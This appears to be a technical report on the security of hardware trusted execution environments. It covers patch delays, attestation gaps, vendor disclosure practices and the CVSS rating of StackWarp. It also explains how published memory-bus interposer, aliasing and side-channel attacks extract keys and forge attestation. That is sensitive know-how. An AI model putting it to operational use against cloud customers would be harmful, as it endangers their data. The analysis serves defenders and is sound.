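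Beekman objects that 12 months is far longer than the industry normally allows for installing security patches. It is also much longer than the delays in the BIOS study, where even Lenovo's median of 125 days for SGX fixes was about a third of Intel's grace period. Cloud companies had the repaired module for the migration flaw before publication, so the default gives them 14 to 17 months in total.

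The argument about personal computers is weaker for a rented server, because a professional operator controls the machine and is paid to maintain it. An operator that needs an extra month can tell its customers, who can then decide whether to wait. With the long default, customers who have never heard of the "early" option take the risk without choosing to.

A long delay is reasonable as an option but a poor default for a product meant to protect customers from the operator. Although an honest operator needs some time to patch after publication, every extra day also helps a dishonest one. A shorter default, with a longer period available on request, would give the cautious setting to the customers least likely to change it.

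Customers who do make their own decisions need accurate information, and Intel has had trouble supplying it. A clinic might want to accept an outdated server if the missing fixes concern a feature it doesn't use, but it needs a list of the remaining flaws to decide. From recovery 18 onwards, Intel's verification software could leave out advisories about the TDX module, although the overall result, such as "OutOfDate", was still correct. Intel released a corrected version in late 2025. Intel (2026) published a medium-severity advisory in August 2026 about missing detail in its verification software for TDX, possibly for the same fault.

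On AMD machines, where Intel's rule does not apply, SEV-SNP customers set their own minimum versions, so they can refuse an old version as soon as they know which one contains the fix. They also have to track every new bulletin, because no default will eventually raise the minimum for them.

### Updates without a restart

Restarting a server interrupts every customer on it, which gives a cloud company a good reason to put off an update. Intel's runtime updates avoid this problem by changing the TDX module and some microcode without a restart. If the operating system or hypervisor does not support runtime updates, the owner can often still avoid a BIOS update by loading the fix after a warm restart.

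Runtime updates have avoided fewer restarts than the number of suitable fixes suggests. Ten of the 16 repairs for the main fourth-generation Xeons can be applied at runtime, but if a recovery includes even one BIOS repair, the whole recovery depends on the board maker and a restart. Three of the four recoveries that affected these chips included at least one BIOS repair. The fourth, Recovery 21, needed only a new TDX module.

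An operator can install the runtime fixes first and update the BIOS later. This closes some of the flaws sooner, but the server won't count as fully patched until the BIOS is updated.

Intel has also made a mistake that penalised operators for using the faster method. Scott_R_Intel reported in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the "early" reference data for recovery 19 required a BIOS update on some machines when a runtime microcode update should have been enough. Customers who had asked for the newest data would have seen properly patched machines as outdated. Intel blamed an "implementation oversight" and planned to correct it. Customers on the default would not have encountered the problem. This is an argument for letting others test new reference data for a few weeks, but not for a year.

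Runtime updates leave a gap that Swidowski and colleagues call critical. An attestation report records the server's patch level only at the time the report is made, and a virtual machine gets no notice if that level later changes. After a runtime microcode update, even new reports don't show the change until the operator restarts the quoting enclave. A virtual machine also gets no notice when a live migration moves it to another server, whose patch level may differ.

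When an update requires a server restart, the clinic's virtual machine has to start again, and the clinic will normally check the server before sending its keys. A runtime update doesn't restart the virtual machine, so it doesn't prompt that check. If the clinic checked the server in January and Intel published a flaw in February, the clinic would not know when, or whether, the operator installed the fix. It would have to trust the operator to install it before anyone exploited the flaw.

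The clinic can reduce this uncertainty by requesting a new report every day and whenever Intel publishes a recovery. If the server has not reached the required level by a deadline, the clinic can stop sending it records. But no report can show whether anyone read the clinic's data before the update, and an attacker who had compromised the server by then may have taken keys that still work elsewhere.

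### How many days a year is a machine exposed?

A simple calculation gives a sense of the scale. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that Intel carries out two recoveries a year and that a fix takes 52 days to reach a typical machine after each one:

2 recoveries × 52 days = 104 days a year

Under these assumptions, the machine has a publicly known, unpatched flaw for about 28% of the year. Different assumptions would change this figure a great deal.

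| Assumption | Exposed days a year |
|---|---|
| Two recoveries, each with the median BIOS delay of 52 days | 104 |
| Two recoveries, with HP's median of 25 days | 50 |
| Two recoveries, with Lenovo's median of 125 days | 250 |
| Two recoveries, with 52 days for the BIOS and 30 more to install it | 164 |
| One recovery, with 52 days | 52 |
| The operator installs every fix before publication | 0 |
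| The operator installs each fix only when Intel's default requires it | 365 |

The number of recoveries depends on the chip. Intel's main fourth-generation Xeons needed three in 2024 and 2025, or 1.5 a year, which would reduce the estimate to 78 days. Third-generation servers needed two in the same period, or one a year.

The 52-day delay is the weakest assumption. It comes from BIOS updates up to 2022 and leaves out the time people took to install them, for which the table's 30 days are only a guess. It doesn't apply to fixes that bypass the BIOS. A cloud company that gets a repair under embargo could finish installing it before the flaw becomes public. The multiplication also assumes that the periods never overlap. If a second recovery arrives before the machine has received the first fix, adding the two delays counts some days twice.

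The risk also varies from one exposed day to another. Some flaws affect only a feature that the clinic has switched off, and others require great skill to exploit. But the calculation counts days only from publication, and the flaw existed before then. Google knew about the migration flaw for months before February 2026, and someone else could have found it during that time. A machine with no publicly known flaws may still have several that only an attacker knows about.

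The 0 and 365 in the table matter more to the clinic than the 104, which is a typical delay for an operator that wants to patch its servers but is held up by suppliers and testing. A dishonest operator will wait as long as its customers allow. If the clinic accepts Intel's default and Intel carries out at least one relevant recovery a year, such an operator can always be missing at least one published fix and still pass the check. If the clinic asks for the "early" data and refuses outdated servers after 30 days, then with two recoveries a year the operator could pass without the latest fixes for at most 60 days a year. The clinic would have to be ready to move its work elsewhere when the 30 days ran out.

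## Which attacks do vendors decline to patch?

Refusing outdated servers protects the clinic only from flaws that the vendor has repaired. Intel and AMD have decided not to patch against some attacks. A server open to one of these attacks still passes attestation as fully up to date, and no later recovery will change that.

Vendors usually decline to patch attacks that fall outside a product's threat model, which defines the attacker abilities the product is supposed to resist. If a reported attack falls within the threat model, the vendor treats it as a vulnerability, which normally means a CVE, a patch and a higher security version number. Otherwise, the vendor treats it as a known limit of the product.

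AMD and Intel both exclude most physical attacks on a running server. AMD wrote in 2020 that SEV-SNP can block offline analysis of memory chips, but that attacks on the memory bus of a running machine are "out of scope" because they are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources. Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Both companies also exclude many side channels, including a large group that AMD describes as "not specifically prevented by any hardware means".

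The boundary between in-scope and out-of-scope attacks is less clear than the vendors' replies suggest. AMD's table of threats has two rows for physical attacks, one for analysing memory offline and one for actively corrupting it. An attacker who only observes traffic on the bus of a running machine does neither, yet AMD cites this table when it declines to fix such an attack.

### Why the same data look the same

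Current server TEEs encrypt memory with algorithms such as AES-XTS, whose output depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same, which is why cryptographers call the encryption deterministic. Because the ciphertext depends on the address, an attacker can't compare ciphertexts to match data stored in two different places.

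Suppose the clinic's program writes each patient's test result to the same address, and the result is either "positive" or "negative". Someone watching the memory sees only two different ciphertexts. They can tell which patients have the same result, and if they learn one patient's result, they can work out all the others.

Intel (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a technical paper on its memory protections. Its processors encrypt each 64-byte line of memory as four separate 16-byte blocks, and an attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their values for each block. This is practical only if a block takes on few values. A block of 16 random bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to list.

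Cryptographic programs often produce blocks that take only a few possible values. A program that signs messages may prepare a small table of numbers and pick entries from it according to the bits of a secret. An attacker who has recorded the table's ciphertexts can recognise each entry the program picks, and so learn the secret a few bits at a time. Code that takes the same time whatever the secret is doesn't prevent this, because the attacker compares ciphertexts, not timings.

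To see the ciphertexts, the attacker puts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

### The attacks on the memory bus

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could spy on enclaves by recording which memory addresses they used, because the processor sends addresses unencrypted. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* (2026) that the equipment for this kind of work cost about $170,000, and that they did theirs for under $1,000.

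| Attack | Published | Memory | What the device does | Products attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Listens | SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Listens | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Makes writes disappear | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. Intel's third-generation Xeons use DDR4, and the later ones use DDR5.

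Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, also for less than $1,000. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying they extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status". Largely the same team then built TEE.fail for DDR5, using second-hand equipment that they say a hobbyist could use.

TEE.fail's main target was Intel's provisioning certification enclave, whose key certifies the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. Chuang and colleagues recovered this key from a machine with the status "UpToDate" by watching it make one signature. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for programs that ran with no protection. Intel versions its keys, so it could raise the version number and give every chip a new one, but the attacker could recover the new key in the same way.

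Protecting Intel's own enclaves better would not be enough either, because in a separate test the team took a private key from an application's enclave without attacking Intel's enclaves.

The researchers also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine. The feature did not stop the attack, because the interposer reads the same ciphertext from the bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though they attacked the version of its code written to resist side channels.

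The attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs. A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine with a GPU checks a report from each. Chuang and colleagues had forged the TDX report, so they could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and run the customer's work outside any TEE. They apparently didn't have to break anything in the GPU, because the customer relies on the virtual machine to show which GPU is doing the work, and the virtual machine's report was false.

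### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel said it had no plans to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it kept that position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, AMD said it would release no mitigations. It said the same four weeks later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail. Both times, AMD's reason was that the attack fell outside its threat model.

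Intel recommended an optional integrity mode, which stores a short check value with each line of memory and can protect against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel offers this mode only on fifth-generation Xeons and the main Xeon 6 processors, and it says Battering RAM was specific to third-generation machines. The owner of a vulnerable server would have to buy a new one to get this mode. The new server would be open to TEE.fail, which an integrity check cannot detect because the attack device only reads data.

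Intel also wrote that relying parties should "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". A cloud company can help by identifying which chips belong to it, so that the clinic can refuse all others. This would block a key stolen from a machine elsewhere, but it also means the clinic has to trust the cloud company to keep attackers, including the company's own staff, away from the hardware.

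### A check at start-up and a device that waits

AMD did repair one attack that used memory hardware, but a better device has since bypassed the repair. In BadRAM, which researchers disclosed in December 2024, the attacker alters a small chip on a memory module that reports the module's size to the computer. The processor then detects more memory than exists, and two addresses can refer to the same physical location, which is called aliasing. The attacker uses one address to tamper with data that the processor protects only at the other. The Record's *BadRAM* puts the cost of the equipment at under $10.

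AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* gives the flaw a CVE and a medium severity score of 5.3. AMD released the necessary firmware to server makers between July and October 2024, before publication. AMD probably treated BadRAM as a vulnerability because the attack doesn't always need physical access. If a memory module's maker has left the small chip unlocked, an administrator may be able to alter it with software.

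The repaired firmware checks for aliases when the server starts. If it finds none, it sets a bit in the attestation report so the customer can see that the check has succeeded since the last restart.

The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally during start-up and creates the aliases afterwards. The bit in the report stays set, correctly recording that there were no aliases when the firmware checked. On SGX machines, the researchers could read and write enclave memory at will. On SEV-SNP, they broke attestation on fully patched systems, according to SecurityWeek. Repeating the check at intervals would help only until someone built a device that could detect it.

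Intel's design had the same gap. Johnson, Makaram and two other Intel engineers wrote in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published by Intel in 2021) that they could not add hardware to detect aliases inside protected memory while the machine was running, so trusted firmware checked for them at start-up. The engineers were worried about malicious software, which cannot rewire a memory slot.

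DDR5 made the aliasing trick impractical, and for about a year the known DDR5 attacks could only observe memory traffic. They also had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) then presented a device that works at full speed and that an attacker can install in minutes. It drops chosen writes, leaving the old data in memory. When the processor later reads the old data, they decrypt correctly, with no sign that they are out of date. The team used this on TDX to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, as The Hacker News notes in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), but a dishonest operator already has that.

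By October 2025, Fortanix had warned Intel about a possible attack using an interposer that could replay old data. Intel also considered that attack out of scope.

Intel's integrity mode would probably not stop DDRop. When a write disappears, the old data and their old check value remain in memory and still match. Intel's 2026 paper lists no protection against replay by a physical attacker in either mode.

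### What it would cost to encrypt memory afresh

Intel once sold a TEE that resisted these attacks. The original SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption on every write. In simplified form, it added a counter to the formula:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

The counter rises with each write, so the encrypted form of "positive" changes every time and an attacker can't recognize it from a dictionary of earlier ciphertexts. If the processor also stores a check value that depends on the counter, it can detect old data, because that data matches an old counter value.

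But the processor has to store the counters. SGX protected 128 to 256 megabytes on personal computers and protects up to 512 gigabytes on servers, according to *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a more scalable design. With one counter for each 64-byte line, 128 megabytes need about two million counters and 512 gigabytes about 8.6 billion. That is too many to fit on the chip, so they have to go into ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace them with old ones. The counters therefore need counters of their own, forming a tree in which each level protects the one below and only the top is kept safely inside the processor.

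Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. Growing from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes, a factor of 4,096 (8⁴), would therefore take either four more levels or 4,096 times as much storage on the chip. Every level takes up memory that the server's owner has paid for, and reading a line may require fetching several levels first. Caching recovers only some of the lost speed. Intel dropped the tree for servers, so protection adds only a small delay to each memory access.

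The trade was reasonable for a product that had to hold whole applications and, later, whole virtual machines. Few customers could have used a 256-megabyte TEE for such work. Intel was also open about the loss. A table in the 2021 paper lists "No" for server SGX under integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks, where the older SGX gets "Yes". For confidentiality, server SGX gets "Yes" with an asterisk, and a note explains that this holds only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once. The corresponding entry in the 2026 paper is "Partial", which is a fairer summary.

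The integrity mode has less overhead because it stores its check values in space that server memory normally uses for error correction, which avoids extra memory traffic. The server can then correct fewer errors, and protection against replay would still need the counters.

None of this can be delivered as a patch, because the encryption engine is a circuit between the processor and memory, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot update it. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes another way to cope with physical attacks, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026", partly because Intel has discontinued the version of SGX that had one.

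Software can reduce the damage a little. Intel suggests mixing random values into sensitive data so that each block has many possible contents. The program needs extra space for the random value and has to change it on every write, because adding it once only makes the attacker's dictionary longer. A developer can protect a few keys this way, but hardly the entire memory of a virtual machine. WireTap proposes, among other changes, that Intel encrypt the signature inside the attestation report.

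### Side channels left to programmers

The other large group of excluded attacks works without an interposer. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host can often see which parts a program is using. If the clinic's program looks up each diagnosis in a table, the host can tell the diagnosis from where in the table the program reads.

*TDXRay* (2026), by Hosein Yavarzadeh, Tristan Hornetz and colleagues, examined how much of a confidential virtual machine's memory activity a host can still see under TDX. The researchers combined four measuring techniques to trace memory accesses down to a single 64-byte cache line. They object that vendors who exclude side channels shift the work to application developers, who have no practical, general tools to measure what their programs leak, let alone stop it.

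AMD checked whether the TDXRay study affected its own products. In a bulletin also called *TDXRay* (2026), it classed all the techniques as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope". It repeated its advice about CounterSEVeillance, which was to avoid code whose behaviour depends on secrets.

AMD originally chose not to defend against some of these attacks, reasoning that watching a program's behaviour usually reveals which code it runs and that customers care more about their data. That reasoning holds for a program that behaves the same way whatever data it processes. But a search, a database query or a lookup in a table of diagnoses behaves differently depending on the data, so someone who watches closely enough also learns about the data.

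Intel also leaves programmers to defend against cache side channels, and one of its defences has made these channels worse. Intel allowed only one version of a memory address in the cache at a time, to prevent untrusted software from misusing the cache against a TEE. Intel acknowledges in its 2026 paper that an attacker can use this mechanism to watch a TEE more precisely, one cache line at a time.

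A vendor may later build defences against an attack it has excluded. After customers told AMD about SNPeek, a toolkit for measuring side channels on SEV-SNP, the company again replied that the techniques were out of scope. But *SNPeek* (2026) reports that AMD also pointed to two features of its Zen 5 processors, Ciphertext Hiding and protected performance counters, that close some of the leaks.

### Older processors

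AMD listed four series of server processors as affected by SNPeek. Only the newest, the EPYC 9005, is based on Zen 5 and has these features. Cloud companies may keep running the 7003, 8004 and 9004 series for years, and customers on those processors have only the advice to write better code.

Other processors get no repairs because they are past Intel's end-of-servicing date. The clinic can recognise these because they no longer pass Intel's attestation. But a third-generation Xeon that is still in service does pass, even though it is open to Battering RAM and nobody will fix that flaw.

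AMD has refused to act on BadFuse, which leaves Milan servers in a similar position, although the attack requires no physical access and AMD still fixes flaws in that generation.

### The case for the exclusion

Intel and AMD published these limits years before the attacks of 2025. To use an interposer, someone has to open the server, fit the device and control the server's operating system or hypervisor. A well-run cloud company can separate the staff who administer the software from those who handle the machines, so an attack may take two dishonest employees instead of one. A TEE can work as Intel and AMD intended against a hacker who breaks in over the network or a curious administrator in another city.

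AMD has also patched a flaw outside its threat model. The flaw, whose repair shows up as a single bit in the attestation report, could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD issued the fix as "defense-in-depth" and extended it to embedded processors by April 2026.

The threat model excluded both that flaw and deterministic encryption, but firmware could fix only the flaw. This difference probably influenced AMD's decision more than the threat model did.

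The repair is hard for customers to verify, though. The same bit indicates both this repair and the BadRAM check, and AMD notes that the boot loader's version number did not change on Milan. Unless another version number rose, a customer may be unable to tell a Milan server with both repairs from one with only the older repair.

The vendors' argument that these attacks are too difficult has weakened since 2020. The attacks are no longer expensive, and brief physical access can be enough. Battering RAM suggests that rogue cloud employees, technicians or the police could get that access, or that someone could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. KU Leuven (2025), where several of the researchers work, also mentions large-scale government surveillance and says the attack leaves no trace.

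Guards at the data centre also give the clinic only limited protection, because a key from any accepted chip will work. An attacker can buy a server and extract its key at home. An administrator who never enters the data centre could then use that key against the clinic. The vendors' argument therefore holds only if the clinic accepts nothing but chips it knows are in guarded buildings.

### When the adversary owns the machine

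The exclusion matters most to people who use a TEE because they do not trust the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own computer, in any location, if it passes attestation. Every participant in these networks can therefore attempt an attack that requires physical access. They can fit an interposer at leisure, without breaking into anything or deceiving an employer, and may earn money by doing so.

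Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the vendors' defence for a similar reason, arguing that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. The vendors' own documents contradict him, because they exclude physical access, but he is right about what many customers think they are buying. A customer who has heard that a TEE keeps data safe from "the operator" is unlikely to assume that this covers only operators who don't open the case.

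The clinic falls between the blockchain networks and a customer who fears only hackers. If it worries about a dishonest administrator, a TEE in a guarded data centre still helps, as long as the clinic restricts which chips it accepts. If it worries that the cloud company might read the records, perhaps under orders from a government, the TEE stops the company's software, but no patch level the clinic could demand would stop a technician whom the company sends with an interposer.

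## How openly and promptly have vendors disclosed flaws?

The clinic can refuse a server with a known flaw only if it has heard about the flaw, usually from the vendor. Chip makers ask people who find flaws to report them privately and keep them secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the vendor prepares a repair. This practice, known as coordinated disclosure, gives honest operators time to patch, but it also leaves the clinic unaware of the flaw for months after the vendor learns of it.

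### From report to advisory

Intel describes its own process in roughly these steps:

1. A researcher or an employee reports a possible flaw. Outsiders use Intigriti, a bug-bounty website.
2. Intel's response team asks for missing details and tries to reproduce the flaw. If it can't, or if no Intel product has the flaw, it tells the reporter and closes the case.
3. Intel scores the severity and plans a repair. If another company's products might have the same flaw, Intel contacts that company.
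4. During the embargo, Intel informs its partners under non-disclosure agreements. Those who must help to build the repair hear first.
5. Intel publishes an advisory, normally on the second Tuesday of a month. It gives the CVE, the severity, the affected products and the recommended action, and credits the reporter if the reporter agrees.

Intel may also pay the finder a bounty.

The disclosure of StackWarp to AMD went similarly. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious host can shift a pointer inside a confidential virtual machine. The team, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, told AMD on 24 March 2025, and AMD acknowledged the report the next day. AMD planned a CVE and set the embargo to end on 15 January 2026. Before that date, it confirmed to the researchers that its customers already had microcode they could load without a restart.

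Rival vendors often publish their responses together. When two university teams revealed new attacks on branch prediction in May 2025, Intel, AMD and Arm responded on the same Patch Tuesday, as Kovacs reported. Intel released microcode, AMD said its processors were unaffected, and Arm revised its guidance.

### Why hardware embargoes run long

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A software maker can often write, test and ship a repair on its own in that time, but a chip maker may have to repair several generations of processor and then wait for board makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies to test the result. If the flaw becomes public before the repair is ready, the chip maker can't simply replace the chips already in use.

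Vendors' own scheduling delays disclosure further. Intel bundles repairs into regular platform updates. Operating-system partners validate the software first, then server makers test early code and build the final version into their products, and publication comes last. AMD postponed disclosure of MilanLaunchy by eleven weeks because the flaw also turned up in a second product line.

A plan to keep flaws secret until repairs are ready can fail, as it did with Spectre and Meltdown. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Google agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 to publish, instead of its usual 90 days, but outsiders worked out much of the secret from changes to Linux, and the companies published six days early. Even after seven months, Intel's first microcode update made some computers restart unexpectedly, and Intel had to tell customers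 to stop installing it.

### The intervals

AMD's bulletins on StackWarp and Fabricked don't include report dates, so the ones below come from the researchers who found the flaws. For RMPocalypse, only the later dates are available.

| Flaw | Reported | First repair | Published | Report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1 June 2017 | Around publication | 3 January 2018 | 216 days |
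| Foreshadow | 3 January 2018 | By publication | 14 August 2018 | 223 days |
| Downfall | 24 August 2022 | 8 August 2023 | 8 August 2023 | 349 days |
| RMPocalypse | – | By 4 September 2025 | 13 October 2025 | – |
| StackWarp | 24 March 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 297 days |
| TDX migration flaw | April to September 2025 | September to December 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 133 to 315 days |
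| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 226 to 256 days |

Every embargo with a known start lasted longer than 90 days, and the recent ones are not clearly shorter than those of 2018. These embargoes covered famous flaws, though, and vendors may handle ordinary ones faster.

For the two AMD flaws whose embargo start dates are known, more than half of the embargo came after the first repair. AMD took 112 days to release StackWarp microcode for all the affected server processors, then kept the flaw secret for another 185 days. The last server repair for Fabricked was ready on 15 December 2025, four months before AMD disclosed the flaw. AMD may have been waiting for repairs to its embedded processors, since it released the repair for one of those series on 13 April 2026, the day before disclosure.

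Some of that waiting is useful, because cloud companies need time to install a repair after AMD releases it. When AMD disclosed RMPocalypse, Microsoft published its own notice the same day, according to Vulners' database entry *CVE-2025-0033*. Microsoft was still working on the repair for the AMD machines in its confidential-computing service, so the embargo ended too early for its customers, even though it had lasted at least 39 days after the first repair.

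But releasing a repair can also help people find the flaw. For servers with AMD's Genoa processors, one BIOS package from December 2025 repaired both StackWarp and Fabricked. Anyone who compared it with the previous package could have started looking for Fabricked four months before customers heard of it. Partners can also leak repairs by mistake. Ormandy (2025) pointed out in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* that a computer maker had apparently leaked the repair for EntrySign before AMD announced the flaw.

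### Who knows during an embargo

In January 2018, leaders of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm and four other technology companies to ask why the companies had kept Spectre and Meltdown secret for so long and how they had decided whom to tell. Intel replied that it had not told the US government's computer emergency team before the flaws became public, because it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited them. It had told a group of large companies whose help it needed with the repairs.

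That choice is easy to defend for an ordinary server but more awkward for a TEE, because the companies that hear first include cloud operators, whom a TEE is supposed to keep out. During an embargo, a dishonest employee at the clinic's cloud company could learn of a working attack while the clinic was still accepting vulnerable servers. Vendors limit this risk by sharing details only with people who need them. They also have no good alternative, since a cloud company can't test a repair it doesn't know about, and telling everyone at once would also give attackers the details.

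Secrecy also doesn't prevent others from finding the same flaw. Several teams discovered Meltdown independently within months of each other. AMD credits StackWarp to the CISPA researchers and to Youheng Lü of the company Schutzwerk, who isn't an author of the paper. If Lü found it separately, at least two parties outside AMD knew about it before publication.

The embargo on StackWarp kept customers from learning about a flaw they could have protected themselves against. The attack works only if a processor core runs two programs at once, and Zhang and colleagues recommend turning that feature off until the repair is in place. SEV-SNP lets a customer refuse to run on a server that has it switched on. The clinic could have done so in March 2025, with some loss of speed, but it had no reason to until the embargo ended in January 2026.

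To reduce this drawback without breaking an embargo, Swidowski and colleagues want Intel to let operators turn off unused features of the TDX module for the whole server, and to show this in the attestation report. A clinic that never needs live migration could then insist on having it off on every server it uses. This would have protected the clinic from some of the migration code's flaws before anyone had found them.

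### What the advisories leave out

Vendors deliberately keep their advisories short. Intel tries to give customers enough to act on without helping attackers, and its response team will not provide details beyond the published text. Yet Intel encourages customers to assess a flaw's impact on their own systems, which is hard to do from a few lines. For complicated flaws, it publishes longer technical papers.

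AMD's notice about Fabricked shows how little a vendor may disclose about a flaw. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that the server's start-up software, which SEV-SNP treats as untrusted, could change the rules that route data inside the processor, so that some of the writes that set up SEV-SNP's protection went to the wrong place. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports and to run a customer's virtual machine in debug mode, and SEV-SNP did not detect either. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw in two sentences, which mention a possible loss of integrity but not debug mode or forged reports.

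The notice is also unclear about which chips have the flaw. AMD says it affects "some Zen 5-based products", but the notice's table also lists new firmware for two older generations, with new minimum versions for customers to require. A clinic using a Milan server, one of those older generations, can't tell from the notice whether it was exposed or AMD was only being careful.

AMD's StackWarp bulletin lacked the minimum versions, the one piece of information a relying party must have, until 27 February 2026, 43 days after publication. AMD called the addition a clarification.

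When outsiders find a flaw, their paper usually supplies the details missing from a thin bulletin, but nobody writes such a paper about flaws that a vendor's own staff find. This limits the benefit of AMD's decision to publish those flaws, which took full effect in 2023, according to Intel. Customers now learn that the flaws exist, but often little else. A typical entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-48509* (2026), has a single sentence about missing checks when the processor sets up its table of memory ownership. The RMPocalypse attack had targeted the set-up of the same table four months earlier, and an outsider can't tell from that sentence whether AMD had found an unrelated bug or a gap in the earlier repair. The same database grades AMD's recent CVE records C, with 63 points out of 100.

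Intel's verification software left out advisories about the TDX module that Intel had already published on its website, so the omission looks like a bug rather than concealment. Still, a clinic that relied on the software to list a server's known flaws could have received an incomplete list for about a year, until Intel released a corrected version in late 2025.

### How StackWarp scored 3.2

A program's stack is an area of memory that records, among other things, where to continue after each subroutine. The processor holds a pointer to the top of the stack. StackWarp lets a malicious host move that pointer by a chosen amount without decrypting anything, so the program reads the wrong value or continues in the wrong place.

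In four attacks, Zhang and colleagues recovered a 2,048-bit private key from one faulty signature, logged in through OpenSSH without the password, gained administrator rights through the sudo program, and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. In CISPA's announcement, *StackWarp*, Theobald (2026) calls the result a complete takeover of the virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.2 out of 10.

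The score comes from a fixed formula. The person scoring a flaw answers eight questions, and each answer has a number attached. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, AMD's answers give these two parts (the impact formula also has a second term, which is too small to matter here):

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.50 × 0.85 = 1.48

impact = 7.52 × (0.22 − 0.029) = 1.44

The formula adds the two, multiplies by 1.08 because the harm spreads from one component to another, and rounds up:

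1.08 × (1.48 + 1.44) = 3.15, which becomes 3.2

Two of AMD's answers lower the score. AMD answered that the attacker needs administrator rights, which gives a value of 0.50; if the attacker needed no rights, the value would be 0.85. It rated the harm to integrity "low", meaning that the attacker can change something but has little control over the consequences. That gives a value of 0.22, while "high" would give 0.56. AMD also answered that the flaw does no harm to confidentiality.

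| Answers | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's: low harm to integrity, none to confidentiality | 3.2 | Low |
| High harm to integrity, none to confidentiality | 6.0 | Medium |
| High harm to both | 7.9 | High |
| High harm to both, and no reduction for administrator rights | 9.0 | Critical |

The last row breaks CVSS rules, since the attack does require those rights. It shows how much the reduction matters for a product meant to resist administrators.

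AMD doesn't explain its answers in the bulletin, but the wording suggests its reasoning. AMD describes an attacker who already has administrator rights, and the only result it lists is "potential" corruption of the stack pointer. On that view, the theft of the key is a later consequence that depends on the software the customer runs. The flaw is also harmless outside a TEE, because an administrator of an ordinary server can already do all of this.

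This defence is weak. Under the CVSS rules, a score should reflect the final outcome an attacker can reasonably be expected to achieve, and the researchers stole a private key in one attack and gained full control of the virtual machine in two others. The attacker also chooses how far the pointer moves, so "little control" is inaccurate. A score of 7.9 would fit the published attacks better.

AMD's own rating of RMPocalypse is also evidence against the 3.2 rating. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) explains that SEV-SNP uses a table to stop the hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory, and that the table also protects itself. It can't do so until the security processor has set it up, and during set-up the main cores could still alter part of it. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack could tamper with a virtual machine and steal all its secrets with a 100%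 success rate.

AMD gave the same answers for RMPocalypse as for StackWarp, except that it rated the harm to integrity as high. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-0033* shows that this one change raises the score from 3.2 to 6.0. AMD again rated the harm to confidentiality as none, although the attack exposes every secret in the virtual machine.

AMD also scores StackWarp under the newer version 4.0 of CVSS, giving it 4.6, a medium rating. A customer who reads only the first number in the bulletin will miss this score. SecurityWeek reported AMD's rating as low.

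Outside bodies rarely correct such scores. The US government's vulnerability database, in NVD's *CVE-2025-29943* (2026), lists AMD's score of 4.6 but no assessment of its own. The American cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as "partial", but it probably relied on AMD's description, since GCVE's *CVE-2025-29943* (2026) shows that it recorded the rating eight minutes after AMD's entry went public. CISA rated the technical impact of RMPocalypse as "total".

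The low score benefits AMD, whatever the reason for it, but it does not prove bad faith. AMD had microcode ready six months before publication, and a company that wanted to hide StackWarp could have said much less about it.

### Source code and joint audits

Vendors have become more open in other ways. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, and AMD released the code of its SEV firmware in 2023. Both companies run bug bounties and have let Google, which rents their TEEs to its customers, examine parts of the design that other outsiders could not see.

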